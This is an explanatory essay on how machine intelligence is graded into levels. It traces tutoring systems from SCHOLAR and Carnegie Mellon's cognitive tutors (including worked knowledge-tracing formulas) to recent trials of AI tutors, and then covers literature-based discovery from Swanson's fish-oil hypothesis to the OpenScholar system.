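# Levels of machine intelligence: from learning assistants and knowledge-synthesis systems to human-level general intelligence

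## What is being sorted when machine intelligence is given levels?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things people ordinarily need intelligence to do, such as writing a letter, recognising a face or choosing a chess move. Researchers and companies often describe its progress in levels, much as engineers grade self-driving cars by how much of the driving the car does. The level that attracts the most attention is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the range of human cognitive abilities. These are the abilities used to work with information, such as analysing, planning and writing, not physical work. Superintelligence is the level beyond AGI, a machine that far exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive tasks.

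People who use the terms "machine intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) disagree about what they mean. OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that the company's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. Two weeks after the release, Musser (2026) wrote in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties. Both conclusions can be correct because they answer different questions. The disagreement arises partly because "machine intelligence" has long referred to at least four separate aims.

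### Four aims

A learning assistant is software that adapts its teaching to one learner. For example, someone who wants to improve at chess might play against a program every evening, then review the lost games with it to find the mistakes. The program can find better moves than the learner, but the learner has to do the thinking because that is the skill being practiced. The assistant has succeeded if the learner later plays better without it. If the program supplied the moves during a match, the learner would win more games but might learn nothing.

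A knowledge-synthesis system finds, combines and draws inferences from many documents. Suppose a homeowner gives a program thirty reports on heat pumps and asks whether one would suit an old stone house. The program does the reading and much of the reasoning, while the homeowner asks the question and decides whether to trust the answer. The system succeeds if the answer is right and the documents support it, even if the homeowner learns nothing more about heating. A more demanding aim is to reach a conclusion that no single document contains, for example by combining a temperature limit in one report with a measurement in another.

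Augmentation means that a person performs better with a machine than without it. With a grammar checker, for example, the writer decides what to say, the checker marks possible errors, and the writer accepts or rejects each one. The person still does most of the thinking. The natural test is what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) calls an "uplift study", in which researchers compare how well people do a task with an AI system against a baseline, such as people with internet access and no AI. Because performance is measured while the tool is in use, a checker that improves someone's letters counts as successful augmentation even though that person may write no better without it.

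With AGI, a person only has to say what they want, and the machine does the thinking. In an OpenAI video, as Fried reported, Astra formatted a legal contract and booked a tennis court, and the company says the model can also fill out a draft tax return. A machine with the full human range would also have to handle requests its builders had not anticipated. AGI is judged by comparing the machine's own work with people's across nearly all cognitive tasks, so the aim can be met without anyone learning anything or performing better.

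### Two research traditions

The plan for a machine that thinks goes back to August 1955, when McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a two-month study by ten men at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire the following summer, in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky were early in their academic careers. The other two proposers were Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, who had helped design one of its large computers, and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who had developed the statistical theory of information.

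"A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" rests on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely "that a machine can be made to simulate it". Its goals are all things for a machine to do by itself: use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve itself. According to the proposal, a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these in a single summer. Computers of the day might be too slow and have too little memory, but the larger obstacle, according to the proposal, was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of them. The resulting meeting in 1956 is usually treated as the start of AI as a field.

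Other researchers wanted a machine that helps people think. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), Licklider described a partnership in which people set the goals and judge the results while computers do the routine work. Engelbart, in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), looked for ways to directly help individuals understand complex situations and solve problems. Augmentation descends from this work, while AGI descends from the Dartmouth plan. Learning assistants and knowledge-synthesis systems draw on both traditions, since they need a capable machine but exist to help a person who wants to know something.

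### Narrow and general AI

For decades, the programs that came out of the Dartmouth tradition each did one thing. Licklider mentioned one that proved theorems in plane geometry about as fast as Brooklyn high school students and with similar errors, but it could do nothing else those students could do. A system built for one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results or playing chess, is called narrow AI. General-purpose AI can do many different tasks.

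The founders had wanted general programs, and they knew that narrowness was a problem. In his 1986 essay *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy wrote that the lack of generality had been obvious in 1958 and in 1971, and still was. A small addition to the idea behind a program often meant rewriting the program from the beginning. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and their colleagues tried to remedy this with the General Problem Solver, proposed in 1957, which treated a problem as turning one expression into another by a set of allowed rules. McCarthy judged that it failed to be general because most problems do not come in that form, and because rules for rewriting expressions cannot easily hold most of the knowledge that problem-solving needs.

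The knowledge was the harder part. McCarthy's example was MYCIN, a medical program with many rules for inferring from symptoms and laboratory results which bacterium was making a patient ill. It could not express the fact that bacteria are organisms that grow inside the body. Writing such facts in by hand had no natural end, because someone could always think of another exception. One can tell a program that birds fly, then add that penguins, dead birds and birds with their feet in concrete do not, and the list will still be incomplete. McCarthy hoped that better forms of logic would let a program assume that a bird flies unless it has reason to think the case abnormal. But he added that other people's success with different approaches might discourage him from continuing.

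### Language models and agents

Deep learning did bring generality. Programmers build a neural network, a set of simple calculating units in layers, instead of writing down the knowledge themselves. Every connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. During training, the network receives an example and produces an output. An algorithm then compares the output with the correct one and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After an enormous number of such corrections, the network has picked up patterns that nobody specified. The Dartmouth proposal had listed "neuron nets" among its topics, with the comment that the problem needed more theoretical work.

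A language model is a neural network that learns in this way to predict what comes next in a passage of text. For example, the passage might be "The kettle boiled, so she poured the water over the tea leaves in the ...". To rank "pot" or "cup" among the most likely next words, the model needs some grammar and something that works like knowledge of how people make tea. Text touches on nearly every subject, so training on enough of it gives a model some competence in nearly every subject. According to Bengio and colleagues, this stage of training runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then train the model further by rewarding the answers they want. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helps on harder problems.

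Researchers disagree about how much generality this amounts to. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI arrived when machines "started to have language", because the list of things one can ask of a language model has no fixed end. Joscha Bach, another AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the entire internet first and would learn better than people do from far less reading. They differ mainly in what they measure, since Agüera y Arcas looks at the range of tasks and Bach at the efficiency of learning.

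A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools and acting on the results. Developers build one by surrounding a model with software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. This software is called the harness, though Bengio and colleagues call it scaffolding. Asked to arrange a weekend away, a language model writes an itinerary, while an agent built on the same model can search for trains, find that the early one is full, and buy tickets for the later one instead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) identifies this ability to act directly on the surroundings as the important difference between agents and earlier generative models. What a system can do therefore depends on its harness as well as its model, since a better harness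 may let the same model finish a task it had failed.

### Performance, generality and autonomy

Levels of machine intelligence can measure at least three quantities. Performance is how well a system does a task, usually compared with people. Generality is how wide a range of tasks it can do or learn. Autonomy is how much it decides and does without a person directing or approving it. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rank performance and generality together and give autonomy its own scale in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper on levels of AGI.

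A system can perform very well at a task even though few people would call it intelligent. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic, but it has almost no generality, and it has no autonomy because it does nothing until someone presses a key. Morris and colleagues do not count calculator software as AI.

The chess program Stockfish has superhuman performance in one narrow domain. Its autonomy depends on how people use it. It chooses and plays every move without human input when it is an opponent, but when people use it for analysis it only suggests moves, which they can ignore. The program is equally strong and narrow in both cases, so autonomy can change without any change in ability.

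ELIZA, an early chatbot, is a harder case. Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) described a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that let people converse by typewriter about whatever they liked. It searched each sentence for a keyword, cut the sentence up according to a template, and put some of the pieces into a stock reply. Given "It seems that you hate me", it could pick out "you" and "me", keep the words between them, and print "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it printed an empty remark or went back to something from earlier. Weizenbaum had it imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist may pretend to know almost nothing about the real world. A patient who mentions a boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. These rules were enough to keep a conversation going, and *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) reports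 that the restored original code, running for the first time in about sixty years, reproduced Weizenbaum's published dialogue except in two places.

ELIZA had almost no autonomy, because it replied once and then waited for the next line. For Morris and colleagues, generality means the range of tasks at which a system reaches a set standard. ELIZA could respond on any topic but had nothing useful to contribute on any of them, so by that test it was as narrow as the calculator, and it was far worse at its job. The early language models are a better example of breadth with modest performance. Musser describes the first of them as barely articulate but general, and Morris and colleagues placed the ChatGPT of 2023 only at the level of an unskilled human on most tasks, though it did better at short essays and simple programming.

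The three quantities are related. People can sensibly leave a system to work alone only if it is good enough at the work, so Morris and colleagues treat greater ability as making more autonomy possible without requiring it. Definitions of AGI combine the quantities in different ways. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...", while Bengio and colleagues ask only for human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. A machine that did everything as well as people, but only when told to and one step at a time, would meet the second definition but arguably not the first.

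None of the three quantities measures the effect on the user, so it is uncertain whether the four aims belong on a single scale. There is a reasonable case that they do, because one language model can quiz a pupil, compare thirty reports, correct a letter and, inside a harness, run an errand, and improving the model may well help with all of these. But Morris and colleagues give an example that points the other way. They write that even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, there will be reasons to teach a new driver in a car with no automation. The most capable car would be the best for getting across town, but a pupil who only ever rode in it would not learn to drive. It is therefore an open question whether a machine that reached the human level would already be a good teacher, a sound reader of the literature and a useful aid to thought, or whether each of those would still have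 to be built and tested separately.

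## What must a machine do to teach one person?

A tutor needs to know more than the subject. Suppose a student solves 2x + 6 = 12 and writes x = 9. Her tutor has to solve the equation, see that she probably added 6 to the other side instead of subtracting it, decide whether to tell her or let her check the answer herself, and choose words she can follow. Classic intelligent tutoring systems divide the work in a similar way, with a model of the subject, a model of the student, a teaching strategy and an interface.

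The model of the subject contains what the program needs to solve the problems itself, or at least to recognise a right answer. The student model is a running estimate of what this learner knows. The teaching strategy is the set of rules the program uses to pick its next move, such as a hint, an easier problem or a new topic. The interface is what the learner sees and types into. It limits the other three parts, because the program can only judge work it can observe. A page with only an answer box shows that the girl got 9, while a page with a line for each step also shows where she went wrong.

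### From SCHOLAR to the cognitive tutors

The teaching programs of the 1960s used text, questions and expected answers that a teacher had entered in advance. *Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Corbett, Koedinger and Anderson, 1997) calls Jaime Carbonell's SCHOLAR (1970) the first intelligent tutoring program. SCHOLAR stored facts about South American geography as a network of linked concepts, separate from any particular question. It could use a link between Peru and Lima to ask about Peru's capital or to help answer a question about it, so both the student and the program could ask questions. But keeping up a conversation raised hard language problems. According to Corbett and colleagues, researchers became absorbed in those problems and paid less attention to how to use such programs for teaching.

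In 1983 John Anderson's group at Carnegie Mellon University began building what it called cognitive tutors, which followed a student's work on structured problems instead of holding an open conversation. Anderson, Corbett and colleagues explain in *Cognitive Tutors* (1995) that they based the design on a theory that a skill consists largely of many small if-then rules. One such rule in algebra is "if the goal is to find x and the equation has the form ax = b, then divide both sides by a." A student can get the fact behind the rule from a textbook, but learns to use it only by solving problems.

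The program contains the same rules, so it can work through each problem alongside the student. At every step it lists the moves its rules allow and compares the student's move with them. If the move is on the list, the student carries on. If it matches a known mistake, the program prints a short explanation of the error. The group called this model tracing. Its tutor for the programming language LISP checked code almost symbol by symbol. It supplied the next step only if the student asked for an explanation or seemed lost, meaning the student had repeated the same type of error three times or made two mistakes the program could not identify.

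In the best cases, students reached the same level as conventionally taught students in a third of the time, though some early evaluations found no significant gain. The group's algebra tutor went into Pittsburgh high schools in 1992. On year-end tests of realistic problems, its students scored about one standard deviation above comparable students in traditional classes, which puts the average tutored student ahead of about 84 percent of the comparison group. The tutor arrived with a new curriculum, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the software, although Corbett and colleagues had found effects of a similar size with earlier tutors when the curriculum stayed the same. The group also found that the tutors seemed to work better when they appeared to students as tools than when they imitated human tutors.

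### Estimating what a learner knows

Model tracing follows one problem at a time. To choose the next problem, the program needs an estimate that carries over from one to another, and the cognitive tutors got it from a method called knowledge tracing, the subject of Corbett and Anderson (1992), in *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor*. For each rule, the program stores the probability p that the student knows it and updates p after every attempt. It needs three more numbers:

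- the slip rate s, the chance that a student who knows the rule gets the step wrong anyway
- the guess rate g, the chance that a student who does not know the rule gets the step right
- the learning rate t, the chance that a student who did not know the rule picks it up from the attempt

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the estimate after a right answer:

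p′ = p(1 − s) ÷ (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g)

After a wrong answer, the formula becomes:

p′ = ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)(1 − g))

In either case the program then allows for the chance that the student has just learned the rule:

new p = p′ + (1 − p′)t

Suppose that p starts at 0.3, with a guess rate of 0.2, a slip rate of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1. Out of 100 such students, 30 know the rule, and 27 of them answer correctly. Of the 70 who do not know it, 14 guess correctly. That makes 41 right answers, 27 of them from students who know the rule, so p′ is about 0.66. A student who does not know the rule has a one in ten chance of learning it at this step, which adds a tenth of the remaining 0.34, or about 0.03, and brings the estimate to about 0.69. A second right answer raises it to 0.92 and a third to 0.98. If the first answer is wrong, the estimate falls to 0.15. A wrong answer after two right ones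 lowers it from 0.92 to 0.63.

Students using a cognitive tutor keep getting problems until the estimated probability that they know each rule in the section is close to 1. This is a form of mastery learning, the idea that a learner should finish one unit before starting the next.

The estimate depends on strong assumptions. This basic version has no term for forgetting, which later versions add. Someone also has to decide what the separate rules are. If the program treats "solving equations" as a single skill, a student who can divide but cannot handle negative numbers will get a middling estimate that is wrong about both. The formula also assumes the answer is the student's own work.

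### What a language model replaces

Experts had to write the rules, hints and error messages of these systems by hand, and start again for each subject. A language model already has a working knowledge of most school subjects and can hold a conversation about them, so a developer can now make a fluent tutor with a page of written instructions, called a prompt. *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* (Burns, 2026) lists dialogue, feedback and writing new content as the parts that language models are beginning to take over. A student can ask a language-model tutor "but why does the 6 have to go?", which a rule-based tutor could answer only if somebody had foreseen the question.

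The new content can be good enough to learn from. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) reports an experiment in which 274 people worked on maths problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no help. Learning gains were 17 percent with ChatGPT's hints and under 2 percent with no help. Gains were larger with ChatGPT's hints than with the tutors' in all four areas of maths, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

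A student model is harder to build from conversations with a chatbot, because knowledge tracing needs a series of right and wrong answers, and the evidence in a conversation is scattered through remarks such as "so I just add it?" *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviews 88 studies of conversational tutors that use language models. Only 20 explicitly estimated what the learner knew, and 14 of those used the estimate to choose what to do next. One experiment in the review suggests that adapting to the learner helps. Over five months in a high school, students whose practice problems adjusted to their progress did better on an unassisted final exam than students who worked through a fixed sequence.

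The teaching strategy is also awkward because developers train language models to give complete, correct answers, while a tutor often has to keep the answer back. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) contrast a mentor, who puts the other person's growth ahead of immediate results, with current AI systems, which they call "fundamentally short-sighted collaborators". The usual remedy is a prompt that tells the model to ask questions and give hints. Some researchers retrain the model instead, but then they have to decide what to reward. Adak and colleagues describe work with simulated students in which rewarding the tutor for solving problems quickly made it give away more solutions, while with stricter teaching students completed fewer problems in the short term.

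### The human standard

Developers like to compare their tutoring software with human tutors, whose effect people long overestimated. In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that students with a private tutor scored two standard deviations above students in an ordinary class, meaning the average tutored student would outscore about 98 percent of the class. Private tutors cost too much for most families, so Bloom asked how schools could get the same result affordably. This "two sigma problem", named after the symbol for a standard deviation, has motivated builders of tutoring software ever since.

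Kurt VanLehn's 2011 review found that human tutoring had less than half the effect of two standard deviations that Bloom had reported, and that good tutoring systems did about as well as human tutors. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) puts the average effect of tutoring programmes at roughly 0.3 standard deviations, based on trials that assigned teaching at random. That moves an average student ahead of about 62 percent of the comparison group. Few things schools do have a larger effect, but it is far smaller than Bloom's figure, so a machine could match a human tutor without coming close to two standard deviations.

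### Trials against teachers and tutors

Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller, who teach physics at Harvard, built a tutor on a GPT model for their own course and tested it with 194 students in the autumn of 2023. Harvard's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) describes the trial, which the researchers published in a journal in 2025. Half the students had the first lesson in class, where they learned in groups with an instructor, and half had it at home with the AI tutor. They swapped for the second lesson the following week. Students scored an average of 4.4 on the test after a lesson with the tutor and 3.6 after one in class, and in the preliminary analysis they learned about twice as much with the tutor.

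The class was a strong comparison because its teachers had refined it over many years. But the team had written the tutor detailed instructions for each lesson, with worked solutions, and students used it at home and could go at their own pace. The trial therefore compares two ways of running a lesson, and it cannot show how much of the difference came from the AI's explanations.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) compared an AI tutor with human tutors in a trial of 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five schools. The AI tutor was LearnLM, a Google model with extra training for teaching, and Eedi is a maths platform used in British schools. When pupils got a question wrong, some received a pre-written hint and others entered a text chat with a randomly assigned tutor, either a human or LearnLM. A human tutor checked every message LearnLM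 drafted and could rewrite it before the pupil saw it.

When pupils then retried the same question, they got it right 93.0 percent of the time after help from LearnLM, 91.2 percent after a human tutor and 65.4 percent after a hint. A better sign of learning is how they did on the first question of the next unit, which covered a new topic and came before any help with it. They got that question right 66.2 percent of the time after LearnLM, 60.7 percent after human tutors and 56.2 percent after hints. LearnLM's lead over hints is much more certain than its lead over human tutors, for which the data are consistent with anything from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead.

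The supervising tutors sent 74.4 percent of the 3,617 drafts unchanged and found only five factual errors. They most often stepped in to change the pace, because LearnLM kept asking questions after pupils had lost patience. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* concludes that AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own". That is a stronger claim than the trial supports, because no pupil used LearnLM without a tutor checking it. The same summary describes a trial of Tutor CoPilot, which suggests replies to human tutors. Among 1,000 elementary school students, those whose tutors had the tool were four percentage points more likely to master a topic, and students of weaker or less experienced tutors gained the most.

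*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tutors without supervisors. Its 2,383 participants, mostly students aged 18 to 23, worked on questions like those on the GRE, a graduate school admission exam. In each session, a participant took a 27-question test in either the Quantitative or the Verbal section. They then spent an hour in a text chat with an AI tutor, on a video call with a human tutor, or watching unrelated videos, before taking another test with new questions. The AI tutors were 13 language models in each section, given brief, general instructions. Handshake AI funded the study, and its researchers recruited the participants through the Handshake platform.

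Participants with an AI tutor gained 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or about one and a half to two extra right answers. They gained 0.58 points less than participants with a human tutor, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 2.18 points less to 1.03 points more. Because a small study can miss a real difference, the researchers set a margin of 4.09 points either way and tested whether the whole interval fell inside it. The interval for the two sections combined fell inside the margin. Quantitative also passed the same kind of test separately, but Verbal did not.

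That margin is generous, at two-thirds of the benefit of AI tutoring over the videos, but even the unfavourable end of the interval is only about a third of that benefit. A bigger weakness in the evidence is that no group spent the hour only on practice questions, so some of the gain may come from practice that needed no tutor.

*StudentBench* also shows that good teaching is hard to recognise by looking at it. Expert tutors clearly preferred some models' lesson plans to others', yet some models that did badly on such ratings produced gains as large as a human tutor's. In Quantitative sessions, faster replies were associated with more messages from the student, more correct practice and larger gains. Gemma 4 31B, one of the smaller models, cost about seven cents a session, compared with a market rate of $75 an hour for a human tutor. It passed its test of equivalence, but Northcutt and colleagues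 tested each model separately without correcting for the number of tests, which makes a pass by chance more likely.

### Lasting learning and ordinary use

None of these trials tested what students remembered weeks later, and few others have. Adak and colleagues sorted their 88 studies by the strongest evidence each offered. Of these, 76 offered evidence that the tutor's replies were at least good teaching practice. Only 10 measured how much people learned, and just one met the review's strict standard for delayed retention or for transfer, which means applying what one has learned to unpractised material. Many of the studies had other purposes, such as building simulated students, so the low count does not mean that the tutors failed. Evaluation was already neglected in 1997, when Corbett and colleagues complained that only about 2.5 percent of the papers at the field's two latest conferences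 compared a program's students with students taught in other ways.

Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, studied more than 6,000 middle-school students in Hamilton County, Tennessee, who used the same maths practice platform with or without an AI tutor. Some had to get three answers in a row right before moving on. Students with the tutor got through fewer questions but recovered better from mistakes. Among those under the three-in-a-row rule, students with the tutor scored about three percentage points higher a week later on the first type of exercise they had practised. The difference is small and only marginally significant, but the comparison isolates the AI's effect unusually well because nothing else differed.

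Over longer periods, students may hardly use the tutor. Oreopoulos and Low followed 18 middle schools in the same county for two school years. Some grades spent their daily remedial maths sessions on the Khan Academy website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gives hints and withholds answers. Scores in those grades rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more over a school year than in other grades, about what practice on the site appears to achieve without AI. Nearly all the students tried Khanmigo, but the typical student sent it nothing on two-thirds of practice days and wrote to it in only 17 percent of exercise sessions that included a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) found something similar in two trials of an AI literacy platform for younger children, where nearly half of those working independently never used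 it.

A student in a daily maths session has to decide to ask for help, and often does not. This may partly explain why gains are small in ordinary schools and larger in short trials. Eedi's platform opened the chat for the pupil after a wrong answer, and the *StudentBench* participants had signed up for a paid study that included an hour of tutoring.

### Help that does the learner's work

Students can also use a tutor heavily and learn less. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which nearly a thousand high-school students practised maths in three groups. One group had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another had GPT Tutor, the same underlying model supplied with teachers' material and instructed to give hints instead of answers. The third had only textbooks and notes. During practice, the GPT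 Base group's grades were 48 percent higher than the textbook group's, and the GPT Tutor group's were 127 percent higher.

Then everyone took an exam without AI. The GPT Base group scored 17 percent below the textbook group. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails generative AI can harm education*, the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the textbook group. Practice grades had more than doubled in the GPT Tutor group and risen by less in the GPT Base group, so success during practice was a poor guide to learning. Bastani and colleagues found that students without the safeguards tried to use the AI as a "crutch".

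Copied answers can mislead knowledge tracing, which counts a right answer as evidence that a student knows a rule because someone who doesn't know it will usually get the step wrong. If a chatbot supplies every answer correctly, the guess rate is 1 and the slip rate is 0, so a right answer gives no information about what the student knows, and the formula leaves an estimate of 0.3 unchanged. A program that still assumed a guess rate of 0.2 would report mastery after three copied answers, and a teacher looking at the homework could make the same mistake.

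Free access to AI does not always harm learning. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 university students studied textbook material for an exam, with rewards for doing well. An AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Students who could use it throughout scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who first had to read on their own. These students had a text to understand and a reason to care about the exam, so they may have had less to gain from collecting answers. If so, the harm depends on whether the AI does the part of the work that the student needs to practise, and limiting the hours of access is a crude way to prevent that.

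Unlike systems built for the other aims, a learning assistant can defeat its purpose by producing perfect work. A more capable model can explain more clearly, but it also gives students more reliable answers to copy, so it is not necessarily a better teacher. Designers have to make sure that students don't benefit from copying. The three-in-a-row rule in Hamilton County was one attempt at this, since a student who got an answer from the AI without understanding it still had to solve the next problem.

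## Can a machine that reads the literature draw new conclusions from it?

A knowledge-synthesis system answers questions from a body of documents, and some questions are harder than others. Suppose a woman has Raynaud's syndrome, in which small blood vessels in the fingers tighten so much in the cold that the fingers go white and numb. She asks the system whether fish oil would help.

If a trial has already tested whether fish oil helps people with Raynaud's, the program only has to find the right passage. If there are several trials, it has to summarise them. If their results conflict, it has to reconcile them, perhaps by finding that one trial tested people who had only Raynaud's while another tested people whose Raynaud's came from another disease. If nobody has given fish oil to people with Raynaud's, the program has to infer an answer that no source states.

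These operations usually get harder in that order, and inference also differs from the rest in how people can check it. A reader can check a summary by going back to the papers, but doing the same for an inference can only confirm the facts it starts from, not whether its conclusion is true.

### Swanson's hypothesis about fish oil

In 1986 Don Swanson, of the University of Chicago's library school, proposed the fish oil treatment from reading alone. According to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, he analysed the article titles by hand.

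*EpiphaNet*, a paper about a later discovery tool, describes how Swanson connected two findings that nobody had put together. He began with papers on Raynaud's, a few of which reported that patients' blood was unusually thick and their red blood cells less flexible than normal. This suggested looking for things that affect the blood, so he searched for articles on blood whose titles did not mention Raynaud's. He found that fish oil in the diet made blood thinner and red cells more flexible.

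The method became known as literature-based discovery. If one set of papers links A to B and another links B to C, but no paper links A to C, then a link between A and C is worth testing. Here A is Raynaud's, B is blood thickness and C is fish oil. In open discovery, the researcher starts with only A and looks for any promising C. In closed discovery, the researcher suspects a particular C and looks for a B that would explain the link, which is a much smaller search.

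Researchers at Albany Medical College soon tested fish oil on 32 patients and reported the results in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). Patients took twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil without knowing which. The researchers timed how long blood took to stop flowing in a finger. After six weeks on fish oil, the median time had risen from about 31 minutes to about 47. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs without another disease, the researchers could no longer trigger an attack in five of the 11 who took fish oil and one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients with secondary Raynaud's, which another disease causes, did not benefit.

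*Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (Swanson, 1989) presented the trial as support for the method. The trial was a success, since a librarian's reading had pointed to a treatment that helped some patients. But it was small, and a longer time before an attack does not show that thinner blood was the reason.

### Why shared words mislead

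Swanson could judge whether a link made sense. The simplest way to automate the method is to skip that judgement and count co-occurrence, meaning that two terms count as linked if they appear in the same document. Preiss, Stevenson and Gaizauskas (2015), in *Exploring relation types for literature-based discovery*, write this as a table with a row and a column for every medical term. The entry a(i, j) is the number of abstracts that mention both term i and term j. Multiplying the table by itself gives a second number for each pair:

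h(i, j) = a(i, 1) × a(1, j) + a(i, 2) × a(2, j) + … , with one product for every term in the table

If h(i, j) is above zero, at least one other term appears with both i and j. If a(i, j) is zero as well, i and j have never appeared together, and the program proposes them as a hidden connection. Suppose three abstracts mention Raynaud's with blood viscosity, five mention blood viscosity with fish oil, and none mentions Raynaud's with fish oil. Blood viscosity then adds 3 × 5 = 15 to h for Raynaud's and fish oil, so the program proposes the pair.

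Using abstracts from 2000 to 2005, Preiss and colleagues' program proposed 14.6 billion pairs. Papers from 2006 to 2010 reported a relation for 762,474 of these pairs, or about one in 19,000. Some of the rest may be discoveries that nobody had made by 2010, but no laboratory could test them all.

One cause is that a few very common terms connect almost everything. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, analysed 12.9 million medical records and found the word "blood" in 17.5 percent of them. Raynaud's and fish oil both appear alongside "blood", but so do mosquitoes and marathon running. Even a rare term usually appears with at least one common term, which links it indirectly to most of medicine.

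To fix this, Wren ranked the links by comparing how often two terms appear together with how often they would by chance. If two unrelated terms each appear in 10 percent of records, they should appear together in about 1 percent. Dividing the actual share by the expected one gives a ratio near 1 for unrelated terms and a higher ratio for related ones. A chain from A to C has two links, and so two ratios. Scoring the chain by the smaller ratio, on the assumption that the weaker link limits the strength of the whole chain, worked best of the methods Wren tried.

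*Computational Literature-based Discovery for Natural Products Research* also points out that co-occurrence does not show how two things are related. Ranking cannot fix this second problem. A paper reporting that fish oil thickens the blood would add as much to the count as one reporting that it thins the blood, even though Swanson's argument would suggest that patients should avoid fish oil if it thickened the blood.

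Programs can do better by analysing the grammar of each sentence and extracting statements such as "fish oil reduces blood viscosity". Preiss and colleagues got 74 million proposed connections with the most selective of three such tools, and later papers stated about one in 84 of them. The comparison somewhat favours these tools, because the researchers used the same three to decide what the later papers stated. Analysing grammar also did not guarantee a sensible reason for a connection. In one run the program linked Raynaud's to fish oil through "patient" and "volunteer helper", and it missed blood viscosity until the researchers set it to treat "Raynaud disease" and "Raynaud phenomenon" as the same thing.

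### How a modern system answers a question

Language models can read a sentence in its context, so they can take over some of the judgement that Swanson supplied. A well-documented example is OpenScholar, from the University of Washington and the research institute Ai2, described in a study that *Nature* published in February 2026. Asai, He and colleagues (*OpenScholar*, 2024) built one version on OpenAI's GPT-4o and another on a much smaller model that they trained themselves. Both versions answer a question in four steps.

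OpenScholar first retrieves passages related to the question. It searches 45 million open-access papers, split into about 234 million passages of 250 words. A small neural network turned each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects have similar lists. When someone asks a question, the network converts it in the same way, and the program selects the 100 passages whose lists are closest to the question's. It adds results from a keyword search and a web search of academic sites.

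This search is fast because the network processed the passages in advance, but that processing could not take the question into account. Someone who asks whether fish oil helps Raynaud's could get a passage on how to store fish oil. In the reranking step, a second network therefore processes the question together with each passage and scores the passage's relevance. The program also considers how often other papers cite the source, and allows at most three passages from any one paper. For questions that need several papers, it keeps the ten highest-ranked passages.

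The language model then drafts an answer that cites those passages. It writes up to three comments on the draft, for example that it covers only one type of study. If something is missing, the program searches again and the model revises the draft. Finally, the model checks the statements that need support and adds a source where one is missing. Because the model is checking its own work, it may repeat a misreading instead of catching it.

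Asai and colleagues removed the steps one at a time and found that reranking, which selects the passages before writing, improved the citations more than checking them afterwards. Without reranking, the smaller version's citation score on computer science questions fell from 47.9 to 28.2 out of 100. Without the citation check, it fell to 44.0.

To compare OpenScholar with people, the researchers had doctoral students and postdocs answer 108 questions in their own fields, spending nearly an hour on each. Other experts preferred the answer from OpenScholar's smaller version to the human one 51 percent of the time, and the answer from its GPT-4o version 70 percent of the time, mostly because OpenScholar's answers covered more.

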